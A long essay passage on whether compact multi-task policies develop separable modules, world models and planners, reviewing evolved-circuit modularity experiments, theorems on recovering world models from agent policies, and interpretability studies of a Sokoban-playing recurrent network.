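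Even if the two were equivalent, weight decay would not rule out scrambling. Suppose one unit computes a feature a and another computes a feature b. They could instead compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with the next layer adjusted to match. If the layers are linear, the network's output and the sum of its squared weights don't change, so weight decay favors neither version. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit, which breaks this exact symmetry, but their features can still overlap, as in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units.

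A penalty on connections is more promising because it discourages communication between parts, whatever their length. Bushnaq pointed to biological studies in which such a penalty led to modularity, and researchers have tested this effect directly in evolved logic circuits.

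## Evolved logic circuits: when selection produces modules

Simulated evolution lets researchers check whether selection for good performance also produces separate parts. The best-known attempt is Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon's *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), which evolved small logic circuits and small neural networks. Designs evolved for a fixed goal were tangled, even when the goal had obvious parts. But when Kashtan and Alon kept switching the goal between different combinations of the same subgoals, a condition they called modularly varying goals, the designs evolved a separate part for each subgoal.

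In the neural network version, the input is a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns count as objects on the left half, and slightly different ones count on the right. Under the fixed goal, a network has to detect whether both sides contain an object (L AND R). Under varying goals, the task alternates every few rounds between L AND R and L OR R. The networks that evolved under varying goals had one group of units for each side and a small final stage that combined the two outputs, so only that stage had to change when the goal switched.

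The logic circuits consist of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. *Facilitated Variation*, a later paper from the same laboratory, again found non-modular circuits under a fixed goal, even though the goal consisted of two exclusive-ors joined by an OR. When Kashtan and Alon began a run with a modular circuit and kept the goal fixed, evolution usually replaced it with a non-modular one.

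### Scoring a network's modularity

These studies measure modularity with a score called Q. For a given division of the network into groups, Q is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups, minus the fraction one would expect by chance. If we ignore the direction of the connections, the formula is

Q = Σ [ℓ/L − (d/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the groups, L is the number of connections in the network, ℓ is the number inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. The network's score is the highest Q that any division gives.

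A network of six nodes arranged as two triangles, with one connection between the triangles, has seven connections. Each triangle contains three of them and has seven of the 14 ends, so dividing the network into the two triangles gives a Q of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all six nodes were connected to each other, there would be 15 connections, and the same division would score 2 × (3/15 − 1/4) = −0.1. It would then be best to leave the network whole, which scores zero.

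Kashtan and Alon use Qm, a version of Q normalised to correct for the scores of random networks. Qm is close to zero for non-modular circuits and typically above 0.3 for modular ones, but its values are not directly comparable with those of plain Q.

Both scores count wires, but a module in Wentworth's sense is a part that exchanges little information with the rest of the system. In a NAND circuit, wire count and information exchange are closely related, because each wire carries at most one bit. In a network with continuous values, one connection can carry much more, and two connections can cancel each other. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* warns that moderate structural modularity does not show that the parts have separate functions, and suggests that separate functions may require extremely narrow bottlenecks between the parts.

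### A module that costs one gate

In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) varied the goal across space instead of time. They evolved four populations of 1,000 circuits, each in its own locality, and a tenth of each population migrated every generation. Every goal was an AND of two subgoals, and each subgoal tested whether two inputs were equal (EQ) or different (XOR). A circuit's fitness was the fraction of inputs it got right, minus 0.05 for every gate beyond the tenth. In some runs, the researchers wiped out a randomly chosen locality every 100 generations and let immigrants recolonise it.

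| Goals in the four localities | Extinctions | Qm with recombination | Qm with mutation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | No | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Same | Yes | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Different | No | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Different | Yes | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Different goals had little effect without extinctions, because each population specialised and immigrants could rarely compete with the locals. The ancestors of the surviving circuits changed locality less than once in 10,000 generations, so in practice they faced a fixed goal. With extinctions, they moved about once every 260 generations and repeatedly had to meet a new combination of subgoals.

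A modular circuit can make such a move easily, because one or two mutations turn an EQ part into an XOR part. If a circuit has 100 possible mutations and needs a particular one, finding it takes about 100 attempts. If it needs three particular ones at once, and none helps without the others, there are about 160,000 combinations to try. Recombination is even faster, because a circuit can take one working part from each parent.

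The modular circuits were also larger, by one gate on average. For the goal (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z), the tangled circuits had 11 gates, and Kashtan and colleagues report that no smaller circuit solves it. The modular circuits had 12 NAND gates, five for each of the two EQ parts and two for the AND. The tangled circuits use one fewer gate because they don't keep these parts separate.

The interface between modules adds to the circuit's size, much as a function call adds overhead to a program. The penalty on gates, which is close to a penalty on the length of the circuit's wiring list, therefore pushed evolution towards the tangled design. A limit of 11 gates would have excluded the modular circuits. The difference is only one gate in 12 and may not carry over to larger systems, but here the shortest implementation did not have separate parts.

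It also would have been impossible to infer the structure from the behaviour. The researchers used an optimisation algorithm to generate about 300 circuits that solve another of the goals perfectly, and the circuits' Qm scores varied widely.

### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. They ran 50 trials of the eight-pixel retina task under each of two conditions, evolving 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations in each trial. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured networks with less wiring, measured by the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. Performance still mattered more, because wiring affected only a quarter of selection decisions.

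| Result | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a unit that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of patterns correct | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from L AND R to L OR R | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from L OR R to L AND R | 222.5 | 12 |

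Clune and colleagues ran extra trials until they had 50 perfect networks from each condition for the adaptation tests, so initial performance does not explain the difference in adaptation speed. The modular networks only had to change how they combined two answers they already computed.

Adding wiring to the selection criteria improved performance. It cannot make the best possible network better, but it can make good networks easier for evolution to find. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to tune.

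They also searched for the best network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. Both modular and non-modular networks could perform perfectly, so selection for performance alone gave modular networks no advantage. But the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs were modular.

Several controls suggest that selection for less wiring caused the effect. Replacing the wiring cost with a random number did not produce the effect, and neither did making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one. Results were similar to the original when the wiring cost counted connections instead of measuring their length, and when the input positions were shuffled so that left and right pixels were mixed together.

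The researchers also gave the networks the task of detecting whether any four of the eight pixels are on. This task depends on all eight pixels together and has no left and right subproblems, but the wiring cost still raised Q, by less than before. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that a network's parts correspond to parts of its task.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) later used this method in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*. Their networks evolved modules arranged in a hierarchy with a connection cost but not without one, even when the task was hierarchical.

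### Why cheap wiring is not a short description

A network with fewer connections often has a shorter description because there is less to list, but it can also have a longer one. The first layer of the retina network has 64 possible connections. If all of them are present with weight 1, the wiring cost is high, but a single short instruction describes the layer. If only 20 are present, chosen at random, the layer has less than a third of the wiring but needs a much longer description, with about 54 bits to specify which connections are present and another 40 to specify their weights if each has four possible values.

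The difference is clearest when a task repeats the same computation. In another experiment, Clune and colleagues evolved networks to compute five separate XORs on five pairs of inputs. A short program would define XOR once and call it five times. A network without loops needs five copies, and the wiring cost includes the connections in every copy. The cost therefore favors keeping the five computations separate, but it doesn't favor sharing one piece among them.

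A penalty on wiring discourages scrambling, while a penalty on description length barely does. A program can recover a 1,000-bit map from its exclusive-or with another string by running one short instruction in a loop, so scrambling adds little to the program's length. A NAND circuit needs four gates for each exclusive-or, so recovering the whole map at once would take 4,000 gates, with wires running to them from both stored strings, and the penalty for those connections would be large.

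This matters for the argument from compactness because the experiments support the claim that pressure against communication separates parts, but not the claim that pressure for short descriptions does. The 11-gate circuit is some evidence against the second claim.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Clune and colleagues also tried modularly varying goals on the retina task. At the most favourable switching rates, varying the goals produced about as much modularity as the wiring cost did in a fixed environment. The effect weakened when the goals changed slowly. Combining varying goals with a wiring cost produced more modularity than either did alone.

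*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) describes another attempt, which failed. A team that John Wentworth mentored at AI Safety Camp evolved networks on the retina task and found tangled designs under both fixed and alternating goals. They tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules, but not the exact selection rule of the 2005 paper, and they did not attempt the logic circuits. Clune and colleagues did see the effect, so it probably depends on details of the evolutionary algorithm.

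The team suggested, plausibly, that repeated switching between the same two goals may favour a tangled network that is especially good at that one switch. A modular network is better prepared for new combinations of subgoals, but alternating between two goals never tests this. The team therefore proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set that shares the same subgoals, so that evolution could not tune a network to any particular switch. They also could not rule out that their algorithm was unable to find the modular solutions.

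Gene-network simulations also give mixed results. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets did not increase modularity for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target genes counted towards fitness.

Whether modules evolve can also depend on how mutations change connection strengths. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, goals in which particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs lead to modules if mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number, but not if they add a random number to it. Multiplication keeps a near-zero connection near zero, so unused connections stay weak, whereas addition keeps moving them away from zero.

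Evidence from evolutionary algorithms may not apply to gradient descent, which trains most modern networks. One reader of the AI Safety Camp team's posts ran a small test using gradient descent. He trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits to output either their sum or a weighted sum whose weights kept changing. Then he replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, on the assumption that a modular network would change less. The relative change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying one. This suggests that varying the goal made the networks modestly more modular, but he ran only about four networks per condition and was not satisfied with his measure.

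The evidence for connection costs is stronger in trained networks. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), reinforcement-learning networks for navigation tasks split into modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the researchers raised the connection cost. When they raised it further, the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal, until both sparsity and performance collapsed. This fits Lucius Bushnaq's argument that training more easily finds networks that tolerate changes to their weights. In comments on johnswentworth's post, Bushnaq, a member of the AI Safety Camp team, recalled that connection costs seemed to increase this tolerance in the team's experiments, and that modular solutions also had it.

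Other recent work points to related pressures. Judging by their titles, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) attributes modules to a penalty based on noise, and *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) attributes them to sparsity, even though its networks also learn many tasks.

However, lower connection cost does not always make networks more modular. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolves recurrent networks to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for accuracy alone reduced their connection cost, but their modularity stayed within a narrow range. In the retina task, by contrast, the networks with the lowest connection cost were the most modular.

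### Whether many tasks are enough

The 2005 experiments produced modules by changing the goal, and the 2013 experiments by penalizing connections. Neither tests whether a broad range of tasks is enough on its own to produce them. Under alternating goals, a network faces one task at a time and can lose its ability to do the previous one, whereas a policy for many tasks must be able to do any of them at any time.

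A single network could perform both retina tasks, L AND R and L OR R, with little extra circuitry. Suppose it receives an extra input that is 0 when the task is L AND R and 1 when it is L OR R. Its final unit could combine this input with the outputs of the left and right modules, and fire when at least two of the three are 1. The same two modules would then serve both tasks. But a non-modular network could also compute the correct output for every combination of pixels and task, and the experiments give no reason to expect selection for performance to eliminate it.

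The five-XOR experiment comes closest to a direct test, because the network has to compute all five functions at once. Networks selected for performance alone almost never developed separate modules for the functions, but they did in nearly every trial when selection also penalized wiring. Five independent tasks were therefore not enough on their own. This is a weak test of breadth, though, because the tasks share no inputs and a feed-forward network cannot reuse one XOR for all of them.

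However, having several tasks at once can favour modules under some conditions, perhaps when the tasks share one part of the behaviour and differ in another. Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner (2010) evolved gene networks for two target patterns that overlapped only in part. According to *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, their model presented the targets simultaneously, and modularity increased.

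In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth concludes from Kashtan and Alon's work that modularity in a system reflects modularity in its environment. The fixed-goal experiments narrow this claim. A goal with clear parts can still produce a non-modular network if those parts never vary separately. Penalizing connections also produces some modularity even when the task has no separate parts.

A wide range of tasks is thus a much weaker reason to expect modules in a compact policy than it first appears. A designer who wants separable parts would do better to penalise communication between them, or to keep presenting new combinations of familiar subtasks. Even then, the parts may not be a world model and a planner. The modules in these experiments followed the divisions of the task, with separate modules for the left and right halves of an image, for individual logic functions, and for movement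 along each axis.

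## Reading a world model out of a policy

The evolved circuits had no environment to predict, so those experiments could not show whether a policy for many tasks needs a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address that question in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can estimate how its environment responds to actions using only the actions the agent would take for each goal.

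### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′|s,a), and the agent always sees which state it is in. Every state must be reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any set of estimates of these transition probabilities with limited error. This definition is narrower than common usage. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to generative video models and learned simulators, among other things.

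The goals consist of simple conditions on states and actions, which the agent must meet now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n conditions has depth n. A composite goal offers several sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for the engineer if the repairs are likely to fail.

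The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time.

### Goals that work like bets

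Suppose a stiff door in a robot's building opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to find this figure. The observer gives the robot a composite goal: either beep or flash a light, then push the door ten times. If the robot beeps, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times; if it flashes the light, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot's choice of signal shows which outcome it is betting on.

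The robot may have to walk back to the door after each push, but it can always get there eventually because every state is reachable, and there is no deadline. Its chance of success therefore depends only on how often the door opens, and no policy can improve on the odds in this table.

| k | Chance of at most k openings in ten pushes | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
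| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot flashes when k is 0, 1 or 2 and beeps when k is 3 or more. The observer divides the value of k at which the robot switches by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A switch at three is compatible with any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35, and longer bets narrow this range. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each k, so the robot never has to push the door.

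An imperfect robot may sometimes take the worse bet. With a failure rate of 50%, it can do so whenever the worse bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it might switch at two, three or four. Richens and colleagues show that the switch is never more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the expected number of openings. A bet on N pushes has depth n = 2N + 1, because each push adds two conditions and the opening declaration adds one. This gives the error bound

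|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate.

For the door, bets on 100 pushes with an optimal robot give an error of at most 0.046, and bets on 10,000 pushes reduce this bound to 0.0046. Longer bets can also make up for poor performance. If the robot has a failure rate of 99%, the bound is a useless 0.46 for 100 pushes but again 0.046 for 10,000. When the failure rate is small and the bets are long, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

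The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an action has a particular outcome once in a thousand tries, the bound for 100 tries is about 0.003, which is three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without a useful estimate of how often such an event happens.

The robot has to declare its bet before it has seen the door move, so it cannot find out the odds by experiment. If it could push the door a thousand times first, it would need no stored information about the door. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence against this view, but the theorem applies only to agents that can also succeed without looking first.

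### Agents with immediate goals

A second theorem concerns myopic agents, which must achieve their goals immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy does not bound any individual transition probability.

If a myopic robot pushes the door instead of pulling it, the observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to open it. But the observer can't tell whether the door opens on 1% of pushes and no pulls, or on 99% of both. To prove the theorem in general, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any transition probabilities.

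This proof uses exact ties, which almost never occur in an environment drawn at random. The theorem shows that myopic choices cannot give a guaranteed estimate of a probability, but they can still contain information about the environment, as even a comparison between pushing and pulling does.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of the conditions.

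| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still worked fairly well, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

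Increasing the depth beyond 100 made little difference, probably because the agents' own estimates were no more accurate. With 10,000 steps and 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 observations will be wrong by about 0.03 on average, close to the error in the table. This fits another result in the paper, that the same method recovers an agent's own world model, even a mistaken one, if the agent performs well by the standard of that model.

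However, these agents were model-based by design. Each stored estimates of the transition probabilities and used them to calculate which bet to take. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model the researchers built in, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires a failure rate below 50%, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, but its choices contain no information about the door. The original theorem can cover agents with failure rates close to 100% only because it assumes they are deterministic.

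If its failure rate is below 50%, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the odds are uneven enough. At a failure rate of 20%, this happens once the better bet's chance of success exceeds 62.5%. The observer now looks for the point where the more likely first action changes. For the door and 100 pushes, the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic robot with the same failure rate.

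Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the robot can bet either that the door will open on its first push or that it will stay shut for s pushes in a row. The door opens on one push with probability 0.3, and stays shut for three pushes with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and for four with 0.7⁴ = 0.240. An optimal robot therefore bets that the door will stay shut when s is three and that it will open when s is four. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With bets on longer runs of both kinds, the error for a deterministic agent falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

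A further extension covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even those where all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the agent only has to choose the better bet and can then move at random. Random movement eventually brings it back to the door as often as the bet requires, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in an environment where all states look the same could be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities.

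This explanation also shows how little planning the theorem requires. To succeed at these bets, the agent needs information about the odds and a way to compare them, but it doesn't need to find a route. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, because random movement would no longer be optimal. Harwood and his co-authors cite Cifuentes's extension of the original theorem alongside another, Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

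### What one reward function reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the goals in the original theorem feel unnatural, and that achieving them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. The bets about the door support this objection, because each bet is about the number that the observer wants to recover.

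They instead study a more conventional goal, maximising a single reward function that assigns a number to each state. The observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible sets of transition probabilities, then learns which policy is optimal. In an environment with n states and m actions, this gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information. The result requires a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and a reward that is not the same in every state. It holds whether the agent maximises its average reward, a discounted sum of rewards, or its total reward over a fixed number of steps (with a minor condition if there is only one step).

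Their proof relies on a symmetry between policies. Suppose two policies differ only at a door, which one pushes and the other pulls. In any environment where the pushing policy is optimal, we can swap the effects of pushing and pulling at the door. The pulling policy then moves through the new environment exactly as the pushing policy moved through the old one, so it earns the same rewards and is optimal there. Every environment has exactly one such partner, and swapping two sets of probabilities doesn't change the volume of a region of environments. The two policies are therefore optimal in equal shares of the possible environments.

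Exchanging actions in several states at once connects any two policies in the same way. There are mⁿ policies, so each is optimal in a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

Harwood and colleagues also have to show that ties between policies are negligible. The difference in total reward between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct an environment in which the two policies earn different rewards, which rules out the first possibility.

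With 100 states and four actions, the optimal policy gives 100 × 2 = 200 bits. The environment has 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free parameters, because the 100 probabilities for each state and action must add up to one. Recording each parameter to about ten bits of precision would take roughly 396,000 bits, so the policy supplies about 0.05 per cent of that.

A policy of this kind is a table of 100 two-bit entries, so it can provide at most 200 bits of information. The theorem shows that every entry is fully informative. With a uniform prior, the agent has some chance of reaching every state in almost every environment, so a wrong choice in any state would reduce its reward.

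The theorem also covers other priors, provided that relabelling the actions in any state leaves the prior unchanged. This condition does not suit a maze, because an observer who knows that "north" means north everywhere would find it very odd if the robot moved south in just one square when told to go north. In such a case, n log₂ m is only an upper limit on what the observer can learn from the policy.

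The uniform prior is also a poor match for compact policies. It makes all 2²⁰⁰ policies equally likely to be optimal, so by the same counting argument as for a random maze, the chance that the optimal policy has a description shorter than 190 bits is less than one in a thousand. A compact policy is likely to be optimal only when the environment and the reward have regularities it can use, and a uniform prior makes such regularities very unlikely. Harwood and colleagues leave a version based on algorithmic information, which would be more relevant here, to future work. They also have no result yet for near-optimal policies or policies that use memory.

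Their theorem gives 200 bits even for an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem about myopic agents because the two measure different things. If pushing and pulling were beforehand equally likely to be the better action, the robot's choice to push provides one bit, but the chance that pushing opens the door could still be anything from 0 to 1.

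### From one task to many

More tasks can reveal more about the environment. The optimal policy for one reward function has at most 200 bits, so recovering about 396,000 bits would take at least 1,980 reward functions. It would probably take more, since policies for similar rewards repeat much of the same information.

The type of goal matters as well as the number of goals. If every action has the same effect, all policies earn the same reward, so reward functions on states would not reveal any transition probabilities, however many were used. The bets would still reveal all of them, because the robot has to predict what the door will do even if it cannot influence the door.

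Each answer to a bet provides at most one bit, so the observer needs many answers. With bets on 100 tries, a binary search finds the switching point for one transition in about seven questions. Recovering all 39,600 parameters would then take about 277,000 questions.

An optimal agent switches exactly at the median, so any two optimal agents in the same environment have the same list of switching points. The questioning procedure is a short program that computes this list from either policy, so the list is a common part of the two policies even if their code has nothing else in common. A common part is a stronger conclusion than the shared information that follows from compactness, but it requires much stronger assumptions about performance.

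### Recovering a model and finding a module

Two policies can have a common part that is not a separate part of either program. For example, an observer can get the same estimates from a robot that stores the transition probabilities, one that stores every answer in a table, and one that scrambles the probabilities with other data by exclusive-or.

If someone oils the door so that it opens on 60% of pushes, an engineer can correct the first robot by editing one number. In the table, the switching point for bets on 100 tries moves from 30 to 60, so the engineer has to change 30 answers.

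A limit on description length would exclude the table, which takes about four million bits, but not the scrambled program. Combining the theorem with a length limit would therefore show that a compact policy stores a lot of information about its environment in some condensed form, but it would not show that this information is separate from everything else.

Harwood and colleagues state that their result does not show what form a world model takes or how it is implemented. Richens and colleagues likewise list as a limitation that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also conclude that a network's activations, the values it computes while running, must encode a world model because its actions depend on them. This is true of the activations from all the questions taken together, but a single run has to produce only one answer, so the activations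 at any one time need not contain the whole model.

The theorem therefore shows only that the policy contains the information, and nothing more about its internal structure. Any two programs with the same behaviour give the same answers, whatever their internal structure, which is why Wentworth does not count behavioural equivalence as progress on the question of structure.

Locating a world model requires examining the network's internal workings, which are the subject of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field often train a probe, a small model that predicts some feature of the environment from a network's activations. They then alter those activations and check whether the network acts as if the environment had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that the probe may contain some of the world model itself. They also argue that the alteration test risks circular reasoning,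 since an agent that responds sensibly to altered activations must already have something like a causal world model. These are reasonable objections to using such tests to prove that a world model exists, but they matter less if the model is already known to exist and the aim is to locate it.

An experimenter could combine the two approaches by asking questions to recover the transition probabilities, altering one piece of the network, and asking the same questions again. If only the door's probability changed, and it changed consistently in bets of every length, this would be good evidence that the piece stores information about the door and that many tasks use it. The test would not detect a planner, because an agent can win all of these bets by wandering at random. Evidence of planning has to come from other tasks, such as the puzzle game Sokoban.

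## A Sokoban network: whether a planner can be isolated

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Wandering at random would soon make a level unsolvable, although it is enough to win the bets about the door.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained neural networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to earn more reward without giving it a model of the game. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no built-in planner either. It usually has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network runs through its layers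 three times, updating each layer's memory in turn. The same weights apply at every square, and a square's new values depend mainly on the squares around it. A final block of weights turns the last layer's output into a move.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 84% for a design that simulates future moves with an explicit model. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and improve with more time to compute, and the DRC did all three. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, and rose by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. However, a good set of heuristics might achieve the same results, so later researchers studied the network's internal workings.

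### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a DRC's memory. For each square, one probe predicts whether a box will leave that square later in the level and, if so, in which direction. Another predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. Each probe takes only one layer's 32 numbers for the square as input and has 160 weights, so it could hardly compute a route by itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the memory. Adding the memory of neighbouring squares to their input made little difference, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

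In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and probed it on the hardest levels. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and the player probe 72.3%. F1 combines the share of real moves that a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are right. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

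In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the probes were unnecessary. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers per square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole grid. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

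To check this division, the researchers erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the difference.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

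Taufeeque's team tested single moves on ordinary levels. In the 2024 experiments, they changed the network's memory until a probe predicted a different direction, and in 2025 they changed its channels directly.

| What the researchers altered | Study | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Player's route, final layer | Bush and colleagues | 98.8% (27.8% with random patterns) |
| Box's route, final layer | Bush and colleagues | 80.6% (4.1% with random patterns) |
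| Box's direction, through a probe | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 49.3% on average, 82.5% at best |
| Player's direction, through a probe | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1% on average, 20.7% at best |
| Box channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 86.3% |
| Player channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 53.2% |
| Four channels that hold the next move | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 99.7% |

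The "at best" figures count a success if the network follows any alternative direction without an obvious dead end. The average is lower partly because the network tends not to follow changes that would leave a box stuck against a wall. The researchers changed only one square, and the memory of the other squares still contained the old plan. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. In the 2025 test, at least, the scores for the player were low because the player's channels affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

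### How the network builds a plan

In their 2025 analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues trace the plan to particular groups of weights, which they call plan extension kernels. Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and its target is on the sixth. The box has to move right from each of squares one to five. In an idealised version of the process, the input weights switch on "right" at square one and at square five, next to the target. The kernels then copy "right" forward from square one to square two and backward from square five to square four. Another pass fills in square three and completes the route.

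Other kernels turn corners by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the network turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

Walls produce negative values in the plan channels. If a route runs into a wall, the kernels spread the negative value back along the route, and a different route can replace it. To test this form of backtracking, the researchers made the negative values positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

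When two routes for the same box are active, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route remains. Removing the weights between two such channels left both routes active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

This explains why extra time helps. When Bush and colleagues gave their network five idle steps, which allow 15 more passes through its layers, the plan they decoded with probes became steadily more accurate. In the 2024 study, six idle steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On the levels the network solved only with this extra time, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

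The network also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. During circles, the plan's F1 score improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other levels.

### Where the planner ends

So researchers can read the plan, and changing it changes behaviour. A module also needs a narrow interface, and here the evidence is mixed.

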